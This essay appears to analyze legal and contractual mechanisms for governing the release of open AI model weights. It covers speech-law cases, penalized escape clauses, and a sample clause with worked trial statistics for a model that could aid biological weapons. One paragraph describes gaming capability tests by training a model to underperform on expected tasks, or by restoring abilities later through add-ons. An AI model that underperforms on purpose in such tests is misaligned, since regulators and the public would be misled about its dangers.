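One legislature can't stop the next from repealing its laws, but it can make repeal expensive. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), Congress had withdrawn favorable accounting treatment that regulators had promised to buyers of failing savings institutions. Congress was free to change the law, but the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. A developer with a contractual right to publish a model that passes its test would have similar protection. People endangered by a model that should have stayed closed would find it harder to show that they had a contract.

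The Constitution may also limit restrictions on publishing weights. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech. A comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla relied on similar cases to warn that export controls on weights could violate the First Amendment. An article in Lawfare argues that there is no First Amendment right to publish weights. The main question is whether weights resemble source code. Programmers read code to learn from one another. People learn almost nothing by reading a model's weights directly, though researchers can study them with software.

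*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* concludes that protecting model weights as speech wouldn't rule out regulation. It adds that due process requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Under a threshold rule, the government would have to decide whether a developer has a right to publish as soon as training ends or only after the model passes its test.

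The free-speech protections that Vagle would build into any licensing system could conflict with the stricter testing rule. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly, allow quick review by a judge and carry the burden of proof. If courts applied that standard to model weights, the government might have to prove that a model is dangerous, and "cannot rule out" would no longer be enough. A developer that accepted the burden of proof by contract, in return for a benefit, would have a weaker case, though courts limit the conditions that governments can attach to benefits.

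Developers can game tests without falsifying results. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tasks it expects in the test, or publish a harmless model and later release an add-on that restores the missing ability. Keeping the test questions secret helps against the first tactic, and a rule that covers the developer's later add-ons prevents the second, but nobody can stop a stranger from writing the add-on.

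A rule that holds firmly can also be wrong. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied this problem in a 1992 paper on monetary policy. A government benefits from appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, because the public then expects low inflation, but the banker may respond too rigidly to a severe shock. In Lohmann's model, the best arrangement lets the government overrule the banker at a cost that is finite but greater than zero. The cost deters the government from doing so in ordinary times, and in extreme conditions the banker gives way far enough that the government has no need to overrule.

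The same reasoning supports an escape clause that penalizes whoever invokes it. Suppose that withholding a model's weights usually does society 20 units of harm, but 200 in a rare emergency when hospitals need the weights to defend themselves. A penalty of 80 for officials who override the commitment would deter ordinary requests and still permit the emergency one. Under the escape clause that METR first proposed, a company would have had to admit the danger and call for state intervention, and Painter thinks companies still need to spell out what such a call involves. Lohmann's solution is harder to apply to open weights, because a government can correct a bad interest rate later but cannot recall published weights. An override that leads to publication should therefore carry a larger penalty than one that delays it.

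### A sample clause

The following clause applies these devices to a hypothetical open-weight model, M, that may be able to help people make biological weapons. The parties would have to negotiate the numbers.

1. *Scope.* The clause covers M, any model its developer derives from it, and any add-on the developer publishes for it.
2. *Warning.* When M answers an agreed set of biology questions as well as an average specialist, the developer notifies the agency within seven days. It doesn't publish the weights until a trial clears them.
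3. *Trial.* The agency chooses a tester by lot and pays it from fees on all developers. The tester removes M's refusals, trains it further on biology and gives it to 100 volunteers with no laboratory experience. Another 100 use only the internet and the AI models available on January 1, 2027. Both groups attempt harmless laboratory work as difficult as making a weapon.
4. *Threshold.* The tester calculates how many percentage points M adds to the volunteers' success rate, with a 90 percent confidence interval. M is below the threshold if the whole interval is under 10 points, and above it if the whole interval is 10 points or more. Any other result is unclear.
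5. *Below.* The developer may publish immediately. The government may not restrict M because of biological risk and owes damages if it does.
6. *Above.* The developer doesn't publish. It may sell access to M with safeguards, on equal terms to all lawful customers, and may request a new trial each year.
7. *Unclear.* The tester repeats the trial within 180 days with 300 more volunteers in each group and combines the results. If they are still unclear, paragraph 6 applies, and vetted researchers may study the weights at a secure site.
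8. *Delay.* If a tester misses a deadline, the agency chooses another, which has 90 days. The weights stay unpublished in the meantime.
9. *Override.* The agency can lift a restriction early only if a panel agrees. Open developers nominate half of the panel and public health bodies the other half. The agency publishes its reasons and waits 60 days.
10. *Breach.* The developer deposits 10 percent of its annual revenue with a third party. It loses the deposit, and any antitrust protection, if it publishes without clearance.
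11. *Changes.* The parties list and explain every change to the clause. A change takes effect after six months and never applies to a model that has already reached the warning level.

Three possible first trials would end differently.

| Trial | Successes without M | Successes with M | Added by M | 90 percent interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 1 point | −4 to 6 | Below |
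| B | 5 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 25 points | 17 to 33 | Above |
| C | 5 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 9 points | 2 to 16 | Unclear |

After trial A, the developer publishes M the same day. The result could be wrong. If 5 percent of volunteers succeed without help, a model that adds 10 points would pass this trial about 6 percent of the time, while one that adds nothing would pass about 94 percent of the time. If someone later finds a way to make M more dangerous, the government can't restrict it under paragraph 5, but by then a restriction would do little. The government can use the new technique when it tests the next model.

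After trial B, the developer sells access and keeps the weights private. Suppose a Chinese company then publishes a model as capable as M. The American developer can't claim that M now adds nothing, because the control group still uses only the AI models of January 2027. It can ask for an override by arguing that holding M back no longer protects anyone, but M stays closed unless both the agency and the panel agree. If the developer earns $5 billion a year, its deposit is $500 million. It might still publish if it stood to gain more than that, and a court order would then have to stop it.

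Trial C leads to the larger trial, which adds 300 volunteers to each group. Suppose 15 of the new volunteers succeed without M and 30 succeed with it. The combined results are 20 of 400 and 44 of 400, so M adds 6 points, with an interval of about 3 to 9, and the developer publishes the weights. If 38 of the new volunteers succeed with M instead of 30, it adds 8 points, with an interval of about 5 to 11, and the weights stay closed. Eight volunteers decide the outcome, so the losing side will probably dispute how the tester trained the volunteers or scored their work. Even if M passes, its developer has waited up to six months, about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones.
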